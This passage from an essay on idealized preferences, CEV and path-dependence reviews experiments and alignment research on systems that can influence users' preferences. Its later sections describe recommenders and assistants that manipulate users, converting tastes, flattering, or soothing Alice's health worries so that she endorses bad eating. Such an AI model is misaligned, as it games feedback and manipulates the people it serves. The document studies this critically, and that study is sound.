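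Letting people refuse keeps more of those benefits available, because someone can agree to try a thing without knowing why it would suit him. But people who say no get no help. Maud would go on avoiding pleasure, and the prejudiced man would keep his prejudice. Ana may also refuse at 1 a.m. what she would accept at breakfast, so a designer who gives her a veto has to decide whether she can use it at any hour. And a veto does little for people who tend to defer, as some of Claude's users may. Joe could say yes to the machines just because galaxy Joe is much cleverer than he is.

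A designer could combine the policies by requiring only Ana's agreement for changes she can easily undo, and requiring that she also understand the reasons for changes she can't. The app could then suggest that she borrow a cello for a month, although it couldn't explain what she would like about it. If she hated it, she would have lost only a few evenings that she would have spent watching dog videos. Joe can't try out galaxy Joe's world for a month, because he would need a different brain to find out whether he liked it.

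## Whether informed reflection leads to one answer

Ana could find out whether she enjoys playing the cello by borrowing one for a month. Larger choices are harder to try out, and her decision may depend on what she learns first. Suppose she has to choose between a quiet life at home and a public one in local politics. She knows little about either and is split 50 to 50. She then studies both. Each life appeals to her more once she knows it well, but the first one she studies gains 20 points and the second gains only 10. If she starts with the quiet life, it rises to 70 and then falls back to 60, so she ends up favouring it by 60 to 40. If she starts with the public life, she ends up favouring that one by 60 to 40, even though she has learned the same facts.

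This is path-dependence, where the result of reflection depends on the order or manner in which a person learns the same information. It is a serious problem for any account on which Ana's good is whatever she would want if fully informed, because she would want different things depending on how she became informed.

Reasoning about facts has a safeguard against this. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that someone will stand against her, then hears one report that triples the odds and another that halves them. The odds should end up at 3 to 2 whichever report she hears first. If they don't, she can use the rules of probability to find her mistake. No similar rule determines how far a fact about a way of life should move her desires. Averaging the results of the two orders doesn't help, since it puts her back at 50 to 50.

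The effect of order might fade if Ana kept going over the two lives. It might also grow, because someone who has begun to favour the quiet life may read about politics less charitably.

Even if the order of the information had no effect, its form could. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, made this point about Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. A person has to learn a fact in some form, and different forms can affect her desires differently. Ana could learn about the quiet life from a table of how she would spend her time over thirty years, or from a film of one Tuesday afternoon. The film would show the afternoon more vividly, but the table would give her a better sense of the thirty years. Brandt required the facts to be as vivid as possible, but that doesn't settle which one she should see. If she sees both, she has to see one first, and the order could affect her desires.

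### Three ways to choose a procedure

If different ways of reflecting lead to different desires, we need a basis for deciding which way counts. Carlsmith considers three: a standard that doesn't depend on the person, her present wishes about how to reflect, and the wishes she would have after reflecting.

Full information is the most plausible independent standard, since a fully informed person makes no mistakes about means. But subjectivists hold that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If Ana values both peace and influence, she could know everything about a life of each and still be torn between them. A theorist can add further conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination or calm, but each of these favours some desires over others. Carlsmith asks why what a person wants when calm should count for more than what she wants when agitated. In astronomy,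 we could answer that calm observers are more often right, but that answer isn't available here if there is no independent truth about what to value.

He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on him and has to decide whether his ideal self has read it. He may well regard the book as a kind of brainwashing before reading it, though afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. Full information seems to include the novel, but that doesn't settle which description is right.

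The second option is to use the person's present wishes about reflection, as CEV does when it extrapolates people "as we wish that extrapolated". This suits subjectivism better, because the standard comes from the person herself. But Ana may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about how to live. Some days she trusts long walks alone, and other days she trusts arguments with her sister. Watson's doubts about second-order desires also apply to her wishes about reflection, which this approach gives authority over all her other wishes. The approach also leaves no room for her to be wrong about how to reflect. If a man prefers to reflect by settling his beliefs now and avoiding all contrary evidence, his ideal self will be permanently ignorant.

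The reply that the man wouldn't choose this method if he were better informed is the third option, and it is circular, because finding out what he would choose after idealization requires a method of idealizing him. A theorist could require only that a procedure be self-approving, meaning that whoever goes through it endorses it at the end. But this test is too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful to the brainwashers. In the toy case, both informed Anas could pass it, because each is glad of how she learned about the quiet life, though only one studied it while her mind was fresh.

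More checking doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking for a thousand years themselves. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years. Whatever limits he picks, a longer or larger process might have found a mistake.

These arguments count against there being a single correct procedure. They would matter much less if most sensible procedures gave the same answer, and whether they do depends partly on how people actually think.

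### What people do when they reconsider

Researchers have studied a small part of this question by showing people that their choices break a rule and letting them think again. One much-studied rule, independence, says roughly that anything two options have in common should make no difference to which of them a person prefers. The economist Maurice Allais devised gambles that lead many people to break it. In the usual version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

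| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Yet A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, as do C and D, and on those tickets the two choices are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the rule, broke it when he first considered gambles like these. He then reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

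In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented other people with explicit arguments for independence and found that they kept violating it. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse recently found the same result in two large studies. Those who kept their preferences may have had a good reason. Gamble A is the only one that can't leave a person with nothing, and someone could understand the argument and still care about that certainty.

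Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested six rules, including independence and transitivity (which forbids circular preferences), on 110 people, most of them students. Participants first decided, with real money at stake, whether to let each rule make a choice for them. About 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, which the researchers included to catch people who would agree to anything. Participants then chose between gambles, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

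There were 468 such conflicts. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of them and dropped the rule in 13%. They left 37% unresolved, perhaps partly because they were tired, and the remaining 3% were mixed cases. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate people's values from their mistakes, because in nearly half of the conflicts people treated their own choices as the mistake. But people resolved the same kind of conflict in opposite ways, so an AI predicting the result of someone's reflection would have to determine whether that person would change their choices or drop the rule.

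The more reflective participants did not agree with each other more, either. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online follow-up with 500 people that covered only the independence rule and included a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If careful thought led everyone to accept independence, we would expect the high scorers to favour it more than the low scorers did, but they favoured it less.

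Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. For just two of the six rules, people were clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was transitivity, and the other was that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should still pick A when C isn't on offer. They found no reliable difference for independence, which agrees with Slovic and Tversky. The null result for a rule about choosing the same way twice is weaker evidence, because so few people had accepted its opposite that there was little to compare.

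They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about dropping option C. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is real, but participants left most violations uncorrected. The data are also noisy, since at least 29% of participants accepted both rules (78% accepted the original and 51% accepted its opposite).

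The way researchers explain a rule might influence whether people follow it. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke rules down into steps that they considered self-evident, and asked 596 Cornell University students to reconsider hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. On average, the new choices fitted almost all of the rules better. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the main ways of testing whether violations are mistakes all involve some "education" or "preaching". Someone who changes an answer after such an explanation may have noticed a mistake or just learned what the researchers consider reasonable.

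Even if reflection made everybody consistent, they might still disagree. In the earlier example, Ana prefers videos to a novel, the novel to sleep, and sleep to videos. She can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences. If she decides she prefers videos to sleep, videos rank highest. If she decides she prefers the novel to videos, the novel does, and if she decides she prefers sleep to the novel, sleep does. All three rankings are consistent, so consistency doesn't determine which preference she should give up.

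In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of information matters, which the experiments on gambles hadn't done. They gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push someone in front of it to save the five. The philosophers' judgements depended on which case they saw first, no less than other academics' did. Making them pause and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

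Order effects might still disappear over the centuries of thought that some versions of extrapolation imagine, which are very different from a short pause. But these philosophers had spent years thinking about arguments professionally. If that much practice doesn't remove the effects, a designer can't assume that a somewhat wiser Ana would be free of them.

### Whether different people would agree

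Path-dependence concerns whether one person would reach the same conclusion by every route. CEV also depends on whether different people would reach the same conclusion. Ana might choose the quiet life whatever order she learned things in, while her sister might just as reliably choose the public one. Each would then have a definite extrapolated volition, but the two would not cohere.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, examines several reasons to hope that people's moral views would converge. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. Many of their moral disputes are really about facts, which very capable AI advisers could settle. Opinion in much of the world has also moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women.

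Moorhouse and MacAskill think these reasons are weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while having different ultimate aims. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences would both cure diseases first. With much better technology, the first might want to put everyone in a state of undifferentiated bliss, which the second might consider a terrible waste. As for moral progress, modern people judge the past by their own values, so history naturally seems to them to have moved in the right direction.

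Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that people may agree now because they have reflected so little. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. In their picture, reflection is at least partly a random walk. If it were entirely random, the typical distance between two people would grow with the square root of the number of steps, to about 14 step-lengths after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Real reflection isn't entirely random, because correcting a shared factual error can move people in the same direction. The comparison shows only that more reflection could increase disagreement as well as reduce it.

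Forethought's strongest argument is that people would have to agree on a lot to reach one answer. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine can have them. People may be more likely to converge if moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but Forethought adds that this truth might seem so alien that few would want to act on it.

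Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. In their example, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each group would get almost everything it wanted. This works because the groups care about different things. If both cared most about what happened on Earth, they would have much less to trade.

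In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further and reject convergence as a starting point. "Axiom of Rational Convergence" is their name for the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions, and they cite Yudkowsky's CEV as an example that relies on it. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They think people's deepest disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. They would therefore let communities shape the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and divide authority among many overlapping bodies.

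The disagreements they point to have survived ordinary education and ordinary amounts of time, but that is only modest evidence that they would survive the far more drastic changes CEV imagines. Yudkowsky also doesn't need people to converge on everything, because CEV is supposed to act only where their wishes cohere. But Leibo and colleagues have another objection, which applies however much people would converge. CEV gives what people would want after idealization more authority than what they want now, so it treats their present disagreements as errors to filter out. If a religious community and its secular neighbours disagree about how to spend a day of rest, it may be that neither side has made an error.

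Their alternative also has a weakness. In the earlier example of the man whose community taught him to be ashamed of harmless desires, an AI system shaped by that community would probably reinforce his shame unless the wider society's limits prevented it. An extrapolation that corrected his false beliefs might help him. Leibo and colleagues leave room for this modest kind of extrapolation, since they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements.

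### Acting without a single answer

An AI could respond to path-dependence by acting only where many procedures agree. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, whatever else they disagreed about, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now. Similarly, both informed Anas might want her to keep in touch with her sister and to avoid debts that would rule out either life. An AI running CEV this way could protect those things and prevent disasters that nearly everyone would reject. But it could not answer Ana's question of whether to choose the quiet life or the public one.

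How much it could decide would depend on how many procedures had to agree. If each of 20 procedures had an independent 95% chance of approving some action, all 20 would approve it only 36% of the time. With 100 procedures, that falls below 1%. A designer would therefore have to accept less than unanimity and judge how much less. The same question about thresholds arises for Yudkowsky's spread and muddle. The designer would also have to decide which procedures to include, since they would agree on almost nothing if the list included brainwashing.

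Agreement can also be misleading. In one thought experiment about CEV, designers who believe in astrology build a simulated world for people to reflect in. They adjust it until the planets govern people's lives there, as they think happens in reality. Everyone who reflects in this world comes to believe in astrology, whatever order they read the books in. Real designers would have subtler false beliefs, but if all their procedures shared one, the procedures could all reach the same wrong answer.

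Another response is to tolerate some vagueness. Some people are clearly bald, although no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Similarly, it may be clear that an informed Ana would want to sleep before driving her parent to the hospital, although nobody can say exactly what "informed" means. CEV could then decide the clear cases without a complete theory of reflection. Ana's choice between the two lives isn't a clear case, because changing only the order of her reading changes the answer.

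An AI could reasonably extrapolate further on questions where Ana has no firm view, such as whether to enter politics, than on questions where she does. Someone could argue that she has nothing to lose if the AI picks a procedure and follows it even in unclear cases, because she gets the right answer if the procedures converge, and no answer is better than another if they don't. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this reasoning suits only people whose values are still unsettled. Ana is already certain that she cares about her parent. If some procedures would end that concern, following one picked at random risks something that matters to her now.

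The third response is to let the actual person choose. In a 2022 paper in *Synthese*, the philosopher Alex Horne describes Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and an interesting life, and above all wants to protect the environment. Several versions of her could be fully informed and perfectly consistent, and each would give her different advice. One is a climate scientist in New York, another is an investment banker in Brussels who funds green technology, and a third is a violent eco-terrorist.

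Horne considers giving priority to the ideal version of Greenie that is most like the actual one. But likeness is hard to measure, and the reason for idealizing her was that her actual outlook contained mistakes. He also considers letting the ideal versions vote. He expects that someone could find a suitable voting system, but Greenie could never work out the result. Even if she could, she might not care about it, because the ideal versions might support the same action for incompatible reasons.

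Horne proposes instead that Greenie should do what her chosen ideal self would want, where the chosen self is the one she would pick if she could survey them all. She would be choosing a trustee to manage her affairs. Horne argues that she can have the final say even though she is the confused person who needed idealizing, because every self she could pick is already informed and consistent.

Horne's proposal is a reasonable account of what Greenie has reason to do, but it is less suitable for deciding what an AI should do. Horne allows that she might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this was what she had been looking for all along. Other people would need protection from that choice, and the method provides none. The proposal also relies on a definite fact about which self she would choose. Horne accepts that without such a fact the original problem would return, and Ana's case suggests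 that there might not be one. Greenie would have to survey her ideal selves in some order, and she might favour whichever she met first.

If Ana really makes the choice, there is a fact about what she chose, even if she could easily have chosen differently. This fits Carlsmith's conclusion that a person eventually has to create some of her values by choosing and can't discover them all by predicting what she would think. He says this is true even if every procedure gives the same answer. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

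On this view, an AI could use CEV to do much of the research for a personal decision, but not to make the decision. It could work out several ways in which Ana might develop, discard any that depended on false beliefs, and describe the rest to her. This method wouldn't work for decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to allow a dangerous technology, because people can't each choose their own answer. They would need to decide together, through institutions like those that Leibo and colleagues want to strengthen.

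The AI would still influence Ana's choice by how it presented the possibilities. Putting them in a random order would only make that influence random. It would do better to tell her that she would probably have leaned towards politics if it had described the public life first. She could then take more time, or reread the descriptions in the other order.

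## Preferences that the question or the system creates

Suppose Ana's app asks her at eleven each night whether she wants to keep watching. On Monday the "keep watching" button is large and highlighted, and she keeps watching. On Tuesday the app highlights "stop for tonight" instead, and she stops. She is equally tired on both nights and knows the same facts about the next morning. Ana may have no preference until she sees a screen, and a designer has no neutral screen on which to ask her, because every screen has some layout.

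Preferences that the question or the system creates are a problem for all three answers to what a person really wants, because each assumes that the preference already exists. The app's layout affects Ana's first-order desires. Her considered view of last night may depend on whether the app asks if she wasted the evening or took some time for herself. An ideal advisor has to start from Ana's own tastes, so if those are unsettled, information alone may not determine what the advisor would want for her.

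*Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that such effects are common. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. The preferences they express can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people tend to value the option they picked more and the other one less, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. If Ana is unsure about the 11 p.m. lock, asking her to approve it could create the approval that the app then records.

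### The rational agent inside

Findings like these are a problem for economists who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. A common response is to treat the odd choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this response relies on an implausible picture of people, in which a rational agent with stable preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell whose defects stop her from getting what she wants. Economists who use this picture assume the inner agent is rational without explaining how she thinks, and Infante and colleagues see no general reason to believe she exists.

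If Ana had stayed up because she misread the clock, a designer could work out what she would have done had she read it correctly, because she was using the time to decide. But she wasn't using the highlighted button as evidence of anything, so removing its influence doesn't uncover her real decision, unless some inner part of her had already made one. A designer could reply that purified preferences are hypothetical, so nobody needs to actually hold them. Critics then ask why a preference that Ana doesn't have should determine what is good for her.

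Fumagalli defends informed preferences against both parts of this objection. He argues that a preference qualifies if it rests on accurate information and is consistent enough with the person's other preferences, whatever mental process produced it. An analyst can check this without assuming that the person has a second, rational self inside. Informed preferences also matter to the person's welfare, because people who act on bad information tend to miss their own goals. *The Econ within or the Econ above* makes a similar reply by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Only procedural rationality seems to need an inner reasoner.

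Sugden has also called the idea that economists can reconstruct purified preferences a mirage, because people's choices often fit several reconstructions that contradict each other. Fumagalli replies that inconsistency is rarely widespread enough to cause this problem. If nine of Ana's choices fit one ranking and a tenth doesn't, an analyst can work from the nine. Other evidence helps too, such as eye-tracking data on which options a person noticed, or factual questions that test whether she understood them. If Ana never saw the "stop" button on Monday, her choice that night was an ordinary mistake, and her choice on Tuesday is the better guide to what she prefers.

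When the conflict remains, an analyst can still set upper and lower limits on how much a person values something. Suppose the app offers to remove advertisements and asks Ana what she would pay per month. She says $3 if the screen first shows a price of $1, and $6 if it first shows $12. The analyst can conclude that the offer is good for her at $2 and bad for her at $8, while leaving open whether it is good for her at $5. But the limits depend on which screens the analyst tried, and a screen that showed $40 might raise the upper limit.

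Fumagalli successfully answers the objection that correcting choices requires a hidden rational Ana, but the defence means accepting that some questions about her preferences may have no answer. If Ana noticed both buttons on both nights and understood what they did, she may have no preference between watching and stopping. The app must still highlight one button or neither, and its choice will affect what she does.

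### A model of preferences that a system can influence

An app that Ana uses every night can also change what she likes. Researchers often leave this out. Smart and colleagues judged that 53% of the alignment papers they reviewed treat values as static, although their reviewers agreed on this question only about half the time.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a system can change a person's preferences. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. The paper adds the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can also change. This state includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same evening can get a different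 score if her state of mind changes.

Suppose Ana likes reading the news. The app could go on serving it, which would leave her preferences unchanged, or it could serve cheap clips. She would dislike the clips at first, but suppose, to keep the example simple, that one evening of them would permanently convert her. The scores per evening are:

| | By her starting preferences | By her preferences after the conversion |
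|---|---|---|
| News | 6 | 3 |
| Cheap clips | 2 | 9 |

Ana's starting self rejects the conversion, because it replaces evenings worth 6 with evenings worth 2. Her final self endorses it, because she now rates the clips at 9 and the news at 3. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*: no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight rules for deciding which scores count. Applied to Ana for a month of 30 evenings, the rules give these results:

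| Rule | Scores that count | What the app does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening, by her preferences at the time | Converts her |
| Final reward | Every evening, by her preferences at the end | Converts her |
| Initial reward | Every evening, by her starting preferences | Serves news |
| Natural shifts reward | Each evening, by the preferences she would have had by then without the app | Serves news, if those would have stayed the same |
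| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the app | Serves news |
| Myopic reward | Tonight only, by her preferences tonight | Serves news |
| Privileged reward | Every evening, by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | Possibly nothing |

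The real-time rule lets the Ana who lives through each evening judge it, which may sound the fairest. Under this rule, an app that plans far enough ahead will accept one bad evening to get a user who is easier to please. Over *N* evenings, news scores 6*N*, while clips score 2 on the first evening and 9 on every later one, for a total of 9*N* − 7. News wins by 12 to 11 over two evenings, but clips win by 20 to 18 over three. Carroll and colleagues proved more generally that, for permanent changes like Ana's, a system with a long enough planning horizon will make the change if the long-run average score is higher after it than it could be without it.

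Planning only one evening ahead would protect Ana here, but it fails when influencing the user raises the score that same evening. Clickbait, for instance, raises tonight's score but later makes users trust the recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

An app that uses only Ana's starting preferences can still change what she wants, though the rule seems to give it no reason to. If another app had converted her to clips before this one learned her preferences, this one would serve clips indefinitely. If she later regained her taste for news by herself, the clips would convert her back. Acting on a person's starting preferences can also change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant encourages him to become one. He finds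 that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets a system influence a person only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as having no system. Suppose Ana's starting and converted selves both rate an evening without the app at 5. News then fails because her converted self rates it at 3, and clips fail because her starting self rates them at 2. A mix of the two also fails. Her starting self needs news on at least three evenings in four to average 5, and her converted self would then average at most 4.5. The app must therefore do nothing. This is very cautious, and the reason is odd, since the Ana who objects to the news will exist only if the app changes her preferences.

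Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues find that some current methods resemble the riskier rules. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them, for example by flattering them or hiding something.

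We also can't tell from the scores whether an influence is bad. If the system showed Ana string quartets instead of low-quality clips, every number could stay the same. She would be bored on the first evening and love the music from then on, and many people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is glad he became one. The same mathematics also fits other stories, including some in which the influence seems desirable.

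### Requiring the final self to approve

*Constructive Alignment* builds on this model and accepts that influence is unavoidable. A system should try to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but several conditions limit how it may do so. One is the paper's own version of reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole course of events, θ is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied she then is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer allows. On its own, this condition approves of converting Ana to cheap clips. Afterwards she has no complaint, so D is zero.

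Two of the other conditions may not stop the conversion either. One limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as her short-term wants and her values. If Ana comes to want the clips and stops disapproving of them, that conflict disappears. Another bars the system from adding factual errors to the beliefs that shape her preferences, but Ana could come to like the clips without forming any false beliefs. A further condition requires the system to keep her future options open while it is unsure what she wants. This might help, though a system that was confident about what she wants would have less reason to keep them open.

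The main protection is a cap on influence. Suppose we measure how far Ana's tastes are from where they would otherwise have been, with 0 for no difference and 1 for a full conversion. The condition adds up this distance night by night and limits the total. With a limit of 20, the app could leave her fully converted for 20 nights or a tenth converted for 200. Even a small change therefore reaches the limit if it lasts long enough, and a lifelong love of quartets would count heavily against it. *Constructive Alignment* describes a second cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance on any one night. With that cap at 0.1, Ana's tastes could never move more than a tenth of the way to a full conversion, however slowly they moved.

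Both caps depend on what "otherwise" means. The converted Ana has changed a great deal compared with an Ana who has no app, but not at all compared with one whom a rival app would have converted anyway. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the comparison open and suggests that an educational system might use a human tutor as its baseline. It also accepts that "how she would be if nobody intervened" is a poor baseline for a person already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The designer therefore has to judge which changes are good before the caps can work as intended.

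### How a system could game each layer

A system can change a person's preferences without intending to. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and changing the person is sometimes the easiest way to raise it.

If the score depends on first-order desires, the app can make Ana want things that are easy to supply, as with the clips. If it depends on what she endorses on reflection, the app can also raise it by weakening her disapproval. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. Eventually she eats badly without guilt and sincerely endorses the result. Asking her for feedback afterward wouldn't reveal the problem, because the assistant has already changed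 what she endorses.

An ideal advisor is harder to influence because she is hypothetical, but the system has to construct her from the actual person. After the conversion, Ana enjoys the clips, and learning how she came to enjoy them may not spoil her pleasure, so her advisor might recommend them. If the result of reflection depends on the order in which facts are considered, a system could also favour whichever order led to the advice that was easiest to follow. A designer could prevent some of this by constructing the advisor once, from Ana before she used the app, but the app would then ignore any good reasons she later had for changing. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward, and Derek's case shows that even a fixed target can lead a system to change someone into a person who rejects that target.

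One partial defence is to ask people before trying to change their preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express a preference about being influenced, and suggest letting reward functions score the move from one set of preferences to another. Ana could then tell the app that it may try to interest her in quartets but not in low-quality clips, although she would score an evening of either as a 2 today. Her answer would separate two cases that the original scores couldn't. But she can consent only to changes she can roughly foresee, and the app's wording of the question could still influence her answer.

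### Values and roles in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* looks for something more stable behind the preferences that people construct, and models a decision in three stages. Ana first evaluates an evening in several separate ways, such as how restful and how amusing it would be. She then weighs these values against each other in the circumstances, which may leave some options unranked, and finally acts. On this model, the highlighted button could change how she weighs amusement against rest at eleven o'clock without changing how much she values either in general. A system that understood both values would have better evidence than her two clicks provide.

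On this view, informed preferences are only a partial solution. They work when someone's preferences change because she has learned something. But her values can also change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, and these may not leave her better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore proposes that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people it affects would negotiate. A good assistant would not assume it knew what Ana wanted, and would leave hard choices to her. It would let her values develop in acceptable ways without manipulating them.

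A standard like this could forbid the app from changing Ana's preferences just to make her easier to please, and nobody would have to decide whether her old or new preferences were the real ones. This is a considerable advantage over the rules that score her evenings. The paper also suggests removing the incentive by building a system that ranks outcomes only when the user's instructions are the same. It would rank good news coverage above bad when Ana asked for news, and good clips above bad when she asked for clips, but it would not favor either request. It is unclear how to build this at scale, and such an app could still change her preferences by accident.

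The question of which layer of desire to follow comes up again when Ana picks up her phone at midnight. A good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. If this means that the app should remind her of her plan to sleep, the standard ranks what she endorses above what she wants at that moment. The word "acceptable" also leaves open which changes to her values the assistant may encourage. The people negotiating the standard would have to settle both points.

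In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to restrict what a system may count as a value. They object that a list of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and that a written principle such as "be helpful" leaves unclear how it applies in a new case. They instead propose "thick" models of value, which record what a value is about and how it connects with a person's reasons and with social practices. For instance, if a user asks for help with healthy living, an assistant might find out that she cares more about feeling lively and enjoying exercise than about her test results.

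In one existing method, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview moves past slogans to what each person would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some participants who at first wanted to quote the Bible ended up looking for ways to connect the girl with mentors who had more experience of life. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and the method combines their judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but, as with the reflective dialogues about respect, it doesn't show that participants already had these values. The language model may also be able to give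 people new values during the interview.

Like accounts that appeal to full information, this approach needs value judgements of its own. Edelman and colleagues openly accept this, saying that building a model requires taking a stance on what values are. The interview method counts only criteria for choosing that are not merely a means to something else, and they hope such models will separate passing wants from lasting values that users would endorse on reflection. This comes close to choosing the second of the three layers. They also suggest accepting a new value as an improvement if the person sees it as correcting an error or omission in an old one. The converted Ana might pass this test, since she could say that she used to take her evenings too seriously and that the clips have corrected this. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

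Richer models of value therefore still require a choice of layer, which is made in the definition of a value, much as a standard for assistants makes it in the description of a role. Putting the choice in a definition still has practical benefits. If the definition excludes cravings, Ana can read it and object that the videos are her only leisure. She would find it much harder to object if a reward model excluded cravings implicitly. But the definition has to allow her objection to count, and if she has used the app for a year before reading the definition, the app may already have influenced what she thinks.
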